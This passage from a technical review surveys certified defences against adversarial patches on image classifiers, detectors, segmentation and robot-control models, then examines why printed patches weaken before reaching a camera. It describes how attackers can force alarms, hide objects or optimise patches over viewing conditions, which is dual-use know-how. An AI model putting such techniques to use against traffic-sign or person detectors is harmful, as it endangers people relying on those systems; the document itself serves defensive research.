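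Column voting can produce such certificates. With 224 columns, each 19 pixels wide, a 32-pixel patch can't overturn a lead of more than 100 votes. If an attacked photograph gets 165 votes for "dog" and 59 for "cat", the lead is 106, so the defence can certify that the clean photograph also had the label "dog". If the votes are 150 to 74, the defence still returns "dog" but can't certify that the clean photograph had the same label.

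### Round-trip certification

An attacker who can't change the label may still be able to remove the certificate. In the voting example, one patch can cut the lead by 100 votes, and an image needs a lead above 100 to be certified. The clean photograph therefore needs a lead above 200, or at least 213 of the 224 votes, to guarantee that it stays certified after the attack. A clean image is round-trip certified if the defence certifies both the image and every patched version of it.

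Attacking a test set can't establish how often this holds, because an untried patch might remove more certificates. Yatsura and colleagues instead check whether the label of a clean image withstands two independent patches, one for the attack and one for the further change the run-time test has to allow for. They tested this on a model that labels every pixel separately, using a patch that covers 0.1% of the image. For 42% of the pixels, the label was correct and guaranteed to withstand two patches.

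By the same reasoning, a norm budget requires doubling the radius instead of adding a patch. If randomized smoothing certifies the clean dog photograph at an L2 radius of 1.16, then, apart from sampling error, an attack of size 0.58 leaves a radius of at least 0.58 around the attacked image, just enough to include the original.

### Why double masking can't certify a successful attack

PatchCleanser's test requires the network to predict the right label under every pair of masks. The right label is unknown at run time, so Zhou and colleagues compare the masked predictions with the network's prediction for the unmasked image. If a patch on a certified photograph of a dog changes that prediction to "cat", the network still predicts "dog" when a mask hides the patch, so the attacked image fails the test. PatchCleanser returns "dog" but can't certify that answer.

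Leaving the unmasked prediction out of the comparison would help only against weak patches, because the masked predictions would still have to agree with one another, and the attacker could prevent this by changing just one. Preparing PatchCleanser for two patches protects the labels of clean images against a second patch, but the test still requires unanimity, which a successful attack breaks. Voting defences don't have this problem because their test can pass with a minority of wrong votes.

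### How MRCert certifies attacked images

MRCert, by Zhou and colleagues, allows the unmasked prediction to be wrong. It looks for a mask that makes the predictions stable, and chooses a label as follows:

1. If the unmasked label stays the same under every pair of masks, return it.
2. Otherwise, look for one mask whose label stays the same when any two more masks are added, and return that label.
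3. Otherwise, look for two masks whose joint label stays the same when any two more are added, and return that label.
4. If all this fails, return the unmasked label.

MRCert issues a certificate if the label predicted for the unmasked image stays the same under any three masks, or if the label predicted under some mask stays the same when any three further masks are added.

Suppose the network labels the clean dog photograph "dog" under every combination of four masks. An attacker then adds a patch that mask *M* hides. With *M* in place, the attacked and clean photographs are identical, so the label remains "dog" whichever three masks the defence adds, and the attacked photograph gets a certificate.

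To show that the certificate is sound, suppose the attacked photograph has a second patch, and let *N* be a mask that hides it. With *M* and *N* both in place, the label is "dog" whichever two masks the defence adds, so step 3 can always find a stable pair if the defence hasn't returned a label earlier. Any label accepted in steps 1 to 3 must stay the same when *M* and *N* are added. Adding them gives "dog", so the defence returns "dog" with or without the second patch.

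The table gives results on clean ImageNet images. A 16-pixel patch covers about 0.5% of the image. The voting defence comes from CrossCert and uses the run-time test of Yatsura and colleagues.

| Defence | Patch width | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Round-trip certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voting | 16 pixels | 71.4% | 50.9% | 30.5% |
| PatchCURE | 16 pixels | 81.6% | 63.5% | not possible |
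| MRCert | 16 pixels | 81.3% | 57.8% | 38.7% |
| Voting | 32 pixels | 71.4% | 41.2% | 12.1% |
| PatchCURE | 32 pixels | 81.4% | 53.4% | not possible |
| MRCert | 32 pixels | 81.3% | 39.5% | 15.6% |

MRCert keeps nearly all of PatchCURE's clean accuracy but loses about 6 points of ordinary certified accuracy for the small patch and 14 for the larger one. Its round-trip certified accuracy also drops steeply as the patch grows, because the network has to recognise the object behind four masks. Zhou and colleagues point out that the round-trip condition is the same as PatchCURE's condition for two patches, and that PatchCURE certifies no images against two 48-pixel patches. The task is easier on ImageNette, which has only ten classes, and MRCert's round-trip certified accuracy there is 66.7% for a 32-pixel patch.

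Zhou and colleagues also attacked 500 ImageNet images. The 16-pixel patches reduced the undefended network's accuracy to 14.6%, and the 32-pixel patches reduced it to zero.

| Defence | Patch width | Right label | Right label, with certificate | Certified share of images that fooled the undefended network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCURE | 16 pixels | 67.6% | 12.8% | 0% |
| MRCert | 16 pixels | 62.4% | 44.2% | 35.1% |
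| PatchCURE | 32 pixels | 62.2% | 0% | 0% |
| MRCert | 32 pixels | 49.0% | 24.8% | 24.8% |

PatchCURE returns the right label more often than MRCert, by 13 points for the larger patch. MRCert's advantage is that the user learns which of its answers have a proof. The 44.2% and 24.8% come from a single attack. A stronger attack could lower them, but only to about the round-trip figures of 38.7% and 15.6%.

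A run-time certificate must also be computed while the system waits for an answer. PatchCleanser's 36 masks form 666 distinct combinations of up to two masks, but 66,711 of up to four. MRCert, which uses PatchCURE's modified transformer, took 34 hours on one graphics processor to certify the ImageNet validation set, or about 2.4 seconds per image.

### Detecting an attack with one round of masks

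Certified detection needs only one mask at a time. The defence classifies the image without a mask and under each mask in a covering set, and raises an alarm unless all the labels agree. If the clean dog photograph passes this test, any patch that changes the unmasked label to "cat" will set off the alarm, because the classifier still outputs "dog" when a mask hides the patch.

Minority Reports, which McCoyd and colleagues tested on small images, would need 36,481 network runs for the dog photograph and a 32-pixel patch, because its mask is only two pixels wider than the patch and has to be placed at every position. Xiang and colleagues reported 74.3% for it on ImageNet, but they used PatchCleanser's much smaller set of masks.

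PatchCensor, by Huang and colleagues, drops tokens from a vision transformer instead of blanking pixels. A 32-pixel patch can touch three tokens across and three down, so each mask removes a 3-by-3 block of tokens, and 144 masks cover every patch position. After the transformer was trained further on images with missing blocks, PatchCensor certified 69.4% of ImageNet images against a patch covering 2% of the image and 45.6% against one covering a quarter of it. PatchCleanser's recovery guarantee covered 20.5% of images at the larger size.

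Detection also works better than recovery for small objects, because most of the image stays visible. On the fifth of ImageNet images with the smallest objects, PatchCensor certified 51.0%, compared with 18.7% for PatchGuard and 11.0% for derandomized smoothing. Part of the difference arises because PatchCensor only guarantees detection, which is easier than the recovery that the other two guarantee.

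A received image is not certified just because it raises no alarm. Suppose the network labels the clean dog photograph "dog", but "cat" when one mask hides the dog's head. An attacker can put a patch under that mask and try to change all the other predictions to "cat". If this works, all the labels agree and no alarm is raised. As Yatsura and colleagues explain, the detection proof requires the clean image to pass the test too, and nobody can check that at run time.

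Huang and colleagues therefore offer a statistical guarantee. If the clean images in use resemble the test set, an attacker can cause undetected errors on at most a fraction of them equal to one minus the certified accuracy. For the 2% patch, this limit is 30.6%.

Many of the uncertified images are vulnerable. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems*, attacked a detector that uses the one-mask agreement test. On almost all the ImageNet images it had failed to certify, they could fool it with a 32-pixel patch without triggering an alarm.

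### False alarms and forced alarms

HiCert (December 2025) uses the network's confidence to certify some of these images. It allows a masked copy of a clean image to have a wrong label, as long as the network's confidence in that label is below a threshold. In use, HiCert raises an alarm if any masked prediction differs from the unmasked one, or matches it with confidence below the threshold.

Suppose the threshold is 0.8, and the model predicts "cat" with a confidence of 0.6 when the mask covers the dog's head. An attacker who places a patch in the area covered by that mask can make every other prediction a confident "cat". But the masked copy doesn't change, so its confidence remains 0.6 and sets off the alarm.

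HiCert raises more false alarms in exchange for more certificates. PatchGuard++ makes the opposite tradeoff by ignoring disagreements in which the network has low confidence. The table compares detectors on ImageNet with a 2% patch, all using the same network, whose clean accuracy is 82.5%.

| Detector | Certified accuracy | False alarms on correctly labelled images | Clean images labelled correctly without an alarm |
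|---|---|---|---|
| PatchGuard++, threshold 0.5 | 61.4% | 5.6% | 77.9% |
| One-mask agreement | 69.3% | 16.0% | 69.3% |
| HiCert, threshold 0.5 | 77.9% | 25.6% | 61.4% |
| HiCert, threshold 0.8 | 82.0% | 48.6% | 42.4% |
| HiCert, threshold 0.9 | 82.4% | 83.4% | 13.7% |

A detector that raised an alarm on every image would have a certified accuracy of 82.5%, since no attack would go undetected. So a detector's certified accuracy means little without its false alarm rate. At a threshold of 0.8, HiCert comes within half a percentage point of the 82.5% maximum, but a fallback has to handle nearly half of the images that the network labelled correctly.

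An attacker can also set off the alarm deliberately by changing a single masked prediction. Xiang and colleagues note that an attacker can make Minority Reports abstain every time. Adding a recovery defence such as PatchCleanser doesn't immediately help. Its second round starts only when the first-round labels disagree, and the same disagreement triggers the detector's alarm, so every label recovered this way would come with a warning.

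Zhou and colleagues try to limit forced alarms with CrossCert, which runs a masking defence and a voting defence on the same image. It returns the masking defence's label and raises an alarm if the voting defence gives a different one. If both defences certify the same label for a clean image, no patch can change either label, so an attacker cannot trigger this alarm. CrossCert also raises an alarm when the masking defence finds no stable label, but its revised search always finds one for a certified image.

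Zhou and colleagues call such images "certifiably unwavering", and they make up to 44.68% of ImageNet. On the remaining images, an attacker may still be able to trigger an alarm. CrossCert's detection guarantee covers more images, 64.8% for a 2% patch, because it only requires that no patch can make both defences give the same wrong label.

### Certified wrong labels

A run-time certificate proves that the model gives the received image the same label as its clean original, but that label may be wrong. If the network labels the dog a wolf under every combination of masks, MRCert will certify "wolf". The certificate is valid, yet it makes the wrong answer look more trustworthy. An attacker can exploit this by choosing a scene that the model already mislabels. Zhou and colleagues warn that voting defences are more exposed to this problem because their clean accuracy is lower.

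PatchCensor's results show roughly how common such labels are. Against a 2% patch, 75.9% of clean ImageNet images passed its agreement test, but only 69.4% passed with the right label. The other 6.5% had a wrong label and no alarm, or about one in 12 of the images that passed. Stricter tests let fewer errors through. With masks large enough for a patch covering a quarter of the image, about one in 18 accepted labels was wrong. On traffic signs, where the network makes fewer mistakes, 1.2% of accepted images had a wrong label for a 2% patch.

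A patch can also suppress an alarm that the clean image would have triggered. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a cliff warning sign that the network misclassifies as a sign lifting the speed limit. The predictions for masked copies of the clean image disagree, so the detector raises an alarm. An attacker might then add a patch that makes all the predictions agree on the wrong label. PatchCensor guarantees detection only if the patch changes the predicted label, and here the label stays the same.

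HiCert's guarantee covers every wrong label, including labels that were wrong before any attack. At a threshold of 0.8, it certified about two thirds of the ImageNet images that the network had misclassified. Each certified image raises an alarm, and so does every patched version of it that the network mislabels. Of the misclassified clean images, 6.1% raised no alarm, compared with 37.9% under the agreement test. But HiCert's certification test uses the true label, so researchers can run it on a labelled test set but not on the images a deployed model receives.

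## Certificates for object detection, segmentation and several labels at once

The guarantee *D*(*x′*) = *D*(*x*) = *y* assumes that the model gives each image one label, but many vision systems give more. A multi-label classifier lists every kind of object in a photograph, an object detector draws a labelled box around each object, and a segmentation model labels every pixel. Requiring the whole output to stay the same would be impractical, because a box that shifts by one pixel would count as a failure. Researchers therefore certify the output piece by piece and report the share of labels, objects or pixels they can guarantee.

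### One yes-or-no question per label

A multi-label classifier makes a separate yes-or-no prediction for each class. *WIP*, a 2024 workshop paper by Jacob, Xiang and Mittal, extends PatchCleanser to these classifiers by applying double masking to each class separately. It certifies a class if the network's prediction for that class is correct under every pair of masks. Each run of the network gives predictions for all the classes, so certifying 80 classes takes no more runs than certifying one.

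Suppose a photograph shows a dog, a bicycle and a person. The test certifies the "yes" for the dog and the person, but not for the bicycle. It also certifies the "no" for every absent class except "cat" and "horse". In the worst case, an attacker removes the bicycle and adds a cat and a horse. Recall is the share of the true labels that the model finds, and precision is the share of its labels that are true. Their certified versions assume this worst case:

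$$\text{certified recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN} = \frac{2}{2+1}, \qquad \text{certified precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP} = \frac{2}{2+2}.$$

Here *TP* counts the true labels with a certificate, *FN* the true labels without one, and *FP* the absent classes without a certificate. No patch within the budget can reduce recall below 67% or precision below 50% on this photograph.

The table gives results for a ResNet on MS-COCO, a dataset with 80 classes of everyday objects. The patch covers 2% of the image.

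| Setting | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| No defence, no attack | 88.07% | 79.23% |
| Defence, no attack | 92.67% | 61.75% |
| Certified | 47.36% | 38.55% |

For every 100 true labels in the test set, the defence guarantees about 39 and can't rule out about 43 false ones.

The defence also lowers recall on clean images by 17 points, whereas PatchCleanser lowered accuracy on ImageNet by less than one point. Jacob and colleagues suspect that the masks hide small objects. The double-masking rule makes this worse for yes-or-no decisions. If one mask completely hides a small bicycle, the network outputs "no bicycle" whichever second mask is added. PatchCleanser treats a stable minority answer as a sign that the mask has removed a patch, so it drops the bicycle. The results for single classes fit this explanation. The area under the certified precision-recall curve, which would be 1 for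 a perfect model, was 0.858 for people and 0.013 for toasters. The undefended model scored 0.961 and 0.333.

### A patch can attack only the labels within its reach

Certifying each label separately overestimates the attacker, who has only one patch and can put it in only one place. In an example from Jacob and colleagues' PatchDEMUX paper, a patch in the bottom left corner might hide the dog or the bicycle, and only a patch near the top might hide the people. When the three labels are certified separately, none gets a certificate, so certified recall is zero. Because no single patch position can affect all three, the attacker can remove at most two labels, which raises certified recall to one third.

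To calculate this, let *v*ᵢ(*r*) be 1 if the defence can't certify label *i* against a patch at position *r*, and 0 if it can. The most true labels that one patch can remove is

$$FN = \max_{r \in R} \sum_i v_i(r),$$

where the sum runs over the uncertified labels that belong to the picture. A similar sum limits the false labels that a patch can add. With PatchCleanser, the calculation needs only one entry per mask, because each mask stands for all the patch positions it hides.

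In the 2024 experiment, this raised certified precision from 47.36% to 49.85% and certified recall from 38.55% to 40.02%. Both figures are still conservative, because they are calculated as if the attacker could use one position to remove labels and a different one to add them.

PatchDEMUX (2025) turns the method into a framework that can use any certified patch defence for single labels. It also replaces the ResNet with a vision transformer and trains it on masked images with Greedy Cutout. The results are given as average precision over recall levels from 25% upward, so they aren't comparable with the 2024 percentages. On MS-COCO, the transformer reached 44.9% certified average precision and 85.3% clean, compared with 91.1% clean for the undefended transformer. Certified average precision was 37.5% for a ResNet with the same kind of mask training and 38.0% for the transformer without mask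 training. The architecture and the training therefore each contributed about seven points, and using the patch's location contributed three.

The certificates weaken quickly as the patch grows. Without mask training, certified average precision was 51.2% for a patch covering 0.5% of the image and 19.7% for one covering 8%. The defence takes 5.7 seconds per image, compared with 0.03 seconds for the undefended model. Protecting a single class takes about a quarter as long, because with 80 classes at least one is more likely to need a long second round of masking.

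### Finding objects that a patch tries to hide

Detection benchmarks usually count a box as correct if it has the right label and overlaps the true box closely enough. The standard measure of overlap, intersection over union (IoU), divides the area the two boxes share by the total area they cover. *ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) defends against hiding attacks, in which a patch makes the detector miss an object. Its default certificate for an object is weaker than the benchmark criterion, guaranteeing only that the output always includes a box with the right label that overlaps the object at all.

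ObjectSeeker divides the image with 30 vertical and 30 horizontal lines. For each line, it blanks one side of the image and runs an ordinary detector on the other, then swaps the sides. This gives 120 masked images. If a patch lies to the left of a dog, blanking everything to the left of a line between them can remove the patch and leave the whole dog visible. The lines don't depend on the patch, so a user can run the defence without knowing the patch's size or shape, although the proof still needs a stated budget.

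The detector may now find the same dog dozens of times, often with boxes around only part of it. ObjectSeeker therefore discards a box from a masked image if more than 60% of its area lies inside a box with the same label from the unmasked image. It merges the remaining duplicates.

An attacker who controls the boxes on the unmasked image could try to use this rule to delete a good box. Suppose a masked image without the patch gives a "dog" box of 1,000 pixels, 800 of them inside the dog's true box. To delete it, the attacker needs another "dog" box that covers more than 600 of those 1,000 pixels. At most 200 of them lie outside the true box, so the attacker's own box must overlap the dog by more than 400 pixels. The dog stays detected either way. In general, a masked box *b* guarantees that some box in the output covers more than a share *T* of the true box *g* if

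$$\frac{0.6\,|b| - |b \setminus g|}{|g|} > T,$$

where |*b*| is the area of *b* and *b* \ *g* is the part of *b* outside *g*. Merging boxes can't reduce this overlap.

The main experiments set *T* to zero, so the guaranteed box might touch only a corner of the dog or be much larger than the dog. Such a box would be a poor basis for judging how far away the dog is.

The table shows the share of all objects that each defence, using the YOLOR detector, certifies against a square patch covering 1% of the image. VOC is a dataset with 20 object classes. A patch is "far away" if it is more than a tenth of the image's height and width from the object, and "on the object" if any part of it lies inside the object's box.

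| Dataset | Defence | Patch far away | Patch nearby | Patch on the object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC | DetectorGuard | 32.7% | 25.1% | 12.0% |
| VOC | ObjectSeeker | 58.9% | 46.7% | 18.0% |
| MS-COCO | DetectorGuard | 13.7% | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| MS-COCO | ObjectSeeker | 41.5% | 28.8% | 15.5% |

These figures use confidence settings at which the detector finds 80% of the VOC objects and 60% of the MS-COCO objects on clean images. ObjectSeeker lowers clean average precision by only about one point. DetectorGuard, an earlier defence, gives a weaker guarantee because it raises an alarm instead of finding the object, and it doesn't certify the label.

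A patch far from an object can hide it only by misleading the detector about the surroundings, and a mask can remove such a patch without touching the object. When the patch is on the object, any mask that removes the patch also removes part of the object. Enlarging the patch from 1% to 10% of the image lowers the results for patches on the object but hardly changes those for distant and nearby patches. An attacker who can put the patch anywhere will put it on the object, and Xiang and colleagues found that certified recall against all positions equals the figure in the last column.

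A stricter certificate, which requires an IoU above 0.5, covered about 50% of the objects in VOC and 40% in MS-COCO against distant patches. Against two patches of 0.5% each that could be on the object, the default certificate covered only 5.1% of VOC objects. That figure isn't fully proven, because the experimenters checked only one in 2,500 of the possible pairs of positions, on 200 images.

### Labels for hidden pixels

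Masking defences for classifiers don't work for segmentation, because the model has to label the hidden pixels too. Yatsura and colleagues fill in the hidden regions with an inpainting model before running the segmentation model. Their method, called demasked smoothing, works with any segmentation model and needs no extra training.

For recovery, the defence divides the image into columns as wide as the patch and makes five masked copies, each showing every fifth column. A patch overlaps at most two neighbouring columns, so it can affect at most two copies. If all five segmentations label a pixel "road", at least three still do after any attack, so "road" keeps its majority. To detect an attack, the defence hides one strip at a time and raises an alarm for each pixel whose label differs from the one in the unmasked image.

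The table gives results for the transformer BEiT on ADE20K, a dataset of varied scenes with 150 classes.

| Guarantee | Patch size | Pixels certified and correct | Certified recall, averaged over classes | Clean mean IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery | 0.5% | 46.2% | 13.0% | 24.9% |
| Detection | 1% | 63.6% | 32.6% | 53.1% |

Recovery reduces the clean mean IoU, the usual measure of segmentation quality, to less than half of the undefended model's 53.1%. Each copy shows only about a fifth of the real image, and the inpainting model predicts the rest. Detection leaves the segmentation unchanged but raises false alarms on 20% of the correctly labelled pixels.

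The 46.2% also overstates how much of a scene is safe, because large areas such as sky and road contain many of the pixels. Averaging over classes lowers the figure to 13.0%. For classes that usually fill more than a fifth of the picture, certified recall is 41.3%.

Yatsura and colleagues couldn't derive a useful certified value for mean IoU. A class's IoU falls with every pixel wrongly assigned to it, and in the worst case an attacker could make the model assign all the uncertified pixels to the same class.

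Researchers have continued to study segmentation under norm budgets. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) still describes the robustness of segmentation models as less studied than that of classifiers. It traces one line of work to a 2021 method that uses randomized smoothing to certify some of the pixels at a single radius. *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (2025) compares randomized smoothing with its own method on street scenes. The guarantee from its own method covers a chosen share of changes drawn at random from within the budget, not every change.

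### Robots that act on camera images

*CertVLA* (Lu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) extends double masking to vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. A movement is a list of continuous numbers, so two masked copies of an image rarely produce exactly the same movement, even without an attack. Requiring all the movements to match would therefore reject almost everything.

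CertVLA therefore allows small differences. On clean runs, it measures how much the movement chosen under mask *i* usually changes when mask *j* is added, and calls this *Q*ᵢⱼ. In use, it looks for a mask *i* that satisfies

$$d(A_{ij}, A_i) \le \tau\, Q_{ij} \quad \text{for every second mask } j,$$

where *A*ᵢ and *A*ᵢⱼ are the movements chosen under one and two masks, *d* is the distance between them, and τ is a tolerance. (The full formula adds a tiny constant to *Q*ᵢⱼ.) One of the second masks hides the patch, so the certified movement must be close to one that the patch hasn't influenced.

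Lu and colleagues set τ so that only a small, chosen share of clean runs fail the test. If masks change the robot's movements a lot, the allowed differences are large and the certificate guarantees less. A whole run gets a certificate only if every movement in it passes. Even then, proving that the robot completes its task requires a further assumption about how it performs under pairs of masks. The patch must also fit inside the assumed square in every camera view, and it may no longer fit when a camera on the robot's wrist moves closer to it.

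Models that describe images in free text pose a similar problem, because two differently worded answers can both be right. A certificate for them would need its own definition of when answers agree.

### Physical attacks and the certificates for detectors

In 2022, Yatsura and colleagues named only two certified patch defences for detectors, DetectorGuard and ObjectSeeker; most others were for classifiers. Neither detector defence limits what Zheng and colleagues call appearing attacks, in which a patch makes the detector report an object that isn't there. ObjectSeeker may give such attacks more chances to succeed, because it adds boxes from 120 masked images, many of which still show the patch.

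Certificates for the exact position of a box exist only in narrower settings. *VerifIoU* (2024) uses interval bounds to prove a minimum IoU for a network that draws a single box around a runway. It doesn't yet handle non-maximum suppression, the step in which ordinary detectors discard duplicate boxes. *COMMIT* (2024) proves a minimum IoU for systems that combine several sensors, but against semantic changes to the scene rather than patches.

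Physical attacks mostly target detectors. Xiang and colleagues review examples such as printed T-shirts that hide the wearer from a person detector, and attacks on traffic-sign recognition. A pattern on a shirt or a sticker on a sign is a patch on the object. ObjectSeeker certified only 12% to 23% of objects against such patches, depending on the detector and dataset.

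## Why printed patches lose strength before they reach the model

An attacker who prints a patch has much less control over its pixels than a patch certificate assumes, because the printer, surface, lighting, camera and camera software all alter the pattern before it reaches the model. Many patches that work well in an image file have little effect after these changes, although some attackers have found ways to recover some of the lost strength.

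### Printing, surface and light

A printer can't reproduce every colour that a screen can show, so it substitutes the closest colours its inks can make. The result also depends on the paper. Some attackers allow for this by optimising the patch with a non-printability score, which penalises colours that printers reproduce badly.

The surface under the patch can then change the pattern's shape. A flat sign keeps it flat, but a shirt creases it, and a curved car door turns part of it away from the camera. Glossy paper can reflect the sun so strongly that part of the pattern looks white.

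The light a camera records from a patch depends on the lighting as well as the ink. Shade darkens the pattern, evening sun reddens it, and the shadow of a branch adds edges that the attacker did not plan. The camera also adjusts its exposure and colour balance to the whole scene, so the same patch can produce different pixel values in front of a white wall than in front of a dark hedge.

### Angle and distance

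The size of a patch in the image depends on its real width *W*, its distance *Z* and the camera's focal length *f*, which engineers often state in pixels. If the patch faces the camera, its width in pixels is

$$w = \frac{f\,W}{Z}.$$

In an image from a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a 30 cm patch is 30 pixels wide at 10 m and 60 pixels wide at 5 m. Halving the distance doubles the patch's width and height in the image, so its area quadruples.

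| Distance | Width in the image | Pixels in the patch | Width of patch that one pixel covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 m | 120 pixels | 14,400 | 2.5 mm |
| 5 m | 60 pixels | 3,600 | 5 mm |
| 10 m | 30 pixels | 900 | 10 mm |
| 20 m | 15 pixels | 225 | 20 mm |

A camera captures the fine detail of a printed pattern only at close range. Suppose the pattern consists of 100 by 100 coloured squares, each 3 mm wide. At 10 m, one pixel averages about 11 squares, so a mixture of red and green appears dull brown. The camera must be within about 3 m for each square to have its own pixel.

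Turning the patch away from the camera by an angle θ reduces its width in the image to roughly *w* cos θ. At 60 degrees the width halves, so the patch at 10 m becomes 15 pixels wide and 30 high. The model then receives a squeezed version of the pattern, which may not have the same effect.

### Blur, noise, compression and resizing

Movement during the exposure blurs the pattern. If a cyclist wearing a patch that appears 30 pixels wide crosses the view at 5 metres per second, 10 metres from the camera, the patch shifts by 5 pixels during an exposure of a hundredth of a second. Poor focus also blurs the pattern. The sensor adds random noise, especially in dim light, and most sensors record only one colour at each pixel, so the camera has to estimate the other two from neighbouring pixels.

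JPEG and video compression save space mainly by discarding fine detail. Software then resizes the picture to the model's input size. Shrinking a frame from 1,920 to 640 pixels across leaves the patch 10 m away only 10 pixels wide.

Even mild resizing can disable a patch. *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of a digital patch that disrupted a vehicle detector. The patch was never printed or photographed, but shrinking either the patch or the image to 89.5% of its size removed the effect completely.

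### Measuring the loss

In *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World*, Biton, Shams and colleagues (2025) compared the same patches before and after printing. They tested five objects, including a cup and a stop sign, on two detectors, with a separate attack for each detector. They ran the attacks with a software library's default settings, printed the patches on an industrial printer costing about $35,000, and photographed the objects from half a metre away.

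The detectors' average confidence in the objects was 0.97 without a patch. Digital patches lowered it to 0.66, but printed ones lowered it only to 0.90, so less than a quarter of the effect remained after printing. The digital attack was itself not very strong. If a detector reports objects with a confidence above 0.5, a common threshold, the digital patches hid an object in two of the ten tests and the printed patches in none.

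Biton and colleagues also found that 99.34% of the pixels differed between the digital patches and photographs of the printed ones, counting even the smallest change. But 78.26% of the pixels also differed between successive photographs of an unchanged scene, taken 30 seconds apart. The size of the changes is more informative. On a scale of 255 brightness levels, the largest change averaged 221 levels after printing and 75 between repeated photographs, though a slight misalignment at one sharp edge could produce a large maximum.

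### Optimising for many conditions

Attackers try to reduce this loss of strength by optimising a patch over many simulated conditions, as Brown and colleagues did with their toaster sticker. This method, known as expectation over transformation, repeatedly varies the patch's size, angle, position or brightness at random and adjusts the pattern to work well on average.

This costs strength under any one condition. Let *s*(*p*, *t*) measure how well pattern *p* fools the model under condition *t*. Then

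$$\max_p \; \mathbb{E}_t\big[s(p,t)\big] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_t\Big[\max_p \, s(p,t)\Big].$$

The right side is the average result if the attacker could use a different pattern for every condition. A printed patch can't change when the camera moves, so the attacker can't do better than the left side.

The method also favours large, visible patterns. Detail that helps at 2 m disappears at 10 m, while a big shape with strong contrast looks similar at both distances. Errors from printing and photography can also easily hide a faint pattern.

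In an early experiment with stop signs, Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017, *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*) needed only tiny changes to fool a detector on a single photograph, but they had to change the sign's appearance considerably to fool it throughout videos of a camera approaching the sign. They made three such patterns that worked reliably when inserted digitally into videos, then printed them and stuck them on a real stop sign. The first two fooled the detector only occasionally. The third was much more extreme and worked better, although Lu and colleagues suggest that poor contrast with a tree behind the sign may have helped.

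*AdvScene* (Yuan and Zhang, 2026) reconstructs real scenes in three dimensions from photographs, attaches a patch to an object in the reconstruction, and renders the scene from many viewpoints. Patches optimised for a single view almost never worked from other views. Optimising over large changes in size, rotation and perspective greatly widened the range of views in which a patch worked, but even larger changes brought no consistent further gain. Simulating only blur or camera defects hardly helped.

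Penalising unprintable colours also made little difference in these tests. But the tests didn't use printed patches, so they can't show how much the penalty helps a patch once it is printed.

Adding more kinds of simulated conditions doesn't always help either. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, optimised some patches with simulated rain, fog, snow and other weather effects. In digital tests of patches placed around a car, those trained with the weather effects lowered the detector's objectness score (its confidence that a box contains any object) by 79%, while those trained without them lowered it by 86%.

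Woo and Lee conclude that simulated weather doesn't improve the attack and may weaken it. But the patches trained with weather effects lowered the detector's average precision more in every comparison. For the patches around the car, for example, it was 4.9% instead of 7.5%. Weather training may therefore have made the attack better at causing detection errors, even though it reduced the objectness score less.

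### Tests at different distances and angles

Zheng and colleagues photographed 30 printed patches for their benchmark of patch defences. They used a phone at distances of 3, 6 and 9 m, under five levels of light and at angles from −90 to 90 degrees, producing 540 frames. Without a defence, the average precision for detecting people rose from 60% to 85% as the distance increased, so the attack became weaker. They describe this as a change between 0 and 9 m, but the nearest distance they list is 3 m.

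The patches also became less effective in brighter light. With the defences running, average precision was 30% to 50% lower when the camera was within about 30 degrees of head-on than at other angles. Eighteen frames per patch are too few to show in detail how distance, light and angle combine.

The ranking of the defences changed too. PAD, one of the best in the digital tests, did worse than many others on the printed patches because it often misclassified people as patches and removed them from the picture.

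*AdvScene* gives a more detailed breakdown by distance and angle. To check their reconstructions, Yuan and Zhang attached printed patches to seven real objects: three road signs, a laptop, a book, an envelope and a binder. They took about 305 photographs per scene and recorded how often a vision transformer gave the label the attacker wanted. They compared these results with two predictions, one from the reconstructed scene and one from the usual shortcut of reshaping a flat image of the patch and pasting it into the picture.

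| Distance | Angle | Printed patch | Flat overlay | *AdvScene* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | under 15° | 62.6% | 50.0% | 58.6% |
| Under 1 m | 15° to 45° | 30.2% | 57.7% | 31.7% |
| Under 1 m | 45° or more | 0.2% | 59.9% | 0% |
| 1 to 3 m | under 15° | 60.7% | 44.5% | 63.7% |
| 1 to 3 m | 15° to 45° | 49.0% | 47.2% | 53.4% |
| 1 to 3 m | 45° or more | 66.9% | 55.6% | 61.6% |
| Over 3 m | under 15° | 24.7% | 13.9% | 42.2% |
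| Over 3 m | 15° to 45° | 20.2% | 8.3% | 34.8% |
| **All photographs** | | **45.3%** | **51.7%** | **46.0%** |

The success rate is 45.3% overall but ranges from almost zero to two thirds. For close views from the side, the flat overlay predicts that the patch will work 60% of the time. A real patch almost never works there because the camera sees it at a steep angle, whereas the overlay still looks much as it does from the front.

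The pattern doesn't fully hold between 1 and 3 m, where the printed patches worked best at the steepest angles. The mix of objects may differ between rows, which could explain this.

Yuan and Zhang argue that researchers should report the range of views in which a patch works in a particular scene, not just whether it works in the view used to design it. In their simulated driving scenes, this range differed between detectors and was often lopsided, because a car passes a roadside sign on one side only.

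*AdvScene* reports 99.3% overall agreement with the real photographs, but this figure compares only the two averages in the last row, where overestimates and underestimates cancel out. By the same measure, the flat overlay scores 93.5%, despite being wrong by 60 points in one row. Beyond 3 m, *AdvScene* overestimates the success of a real patch by about 15 to 17 points. This is a serious limitation for driving, since most road signs are more than 3 m from the camera for nearly the whole approach.

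### Patches seen from the air

Distance is an even greater obstacle for aerial attacks. Hartnett and colleagues used a drone to film a Jeep in the California desert, mostly from a height of 400 feet (122 m). They put printed patches up to 4 feet (1.2 m) wide on the Jeep's roof or on the ground nearby, and tested four versions of a detector. In digital tests, patches had lowered one version's mean average precision from 0.71 to 0.02. In the 22 videos, the team found no frame in which a printed patch worked as intended.

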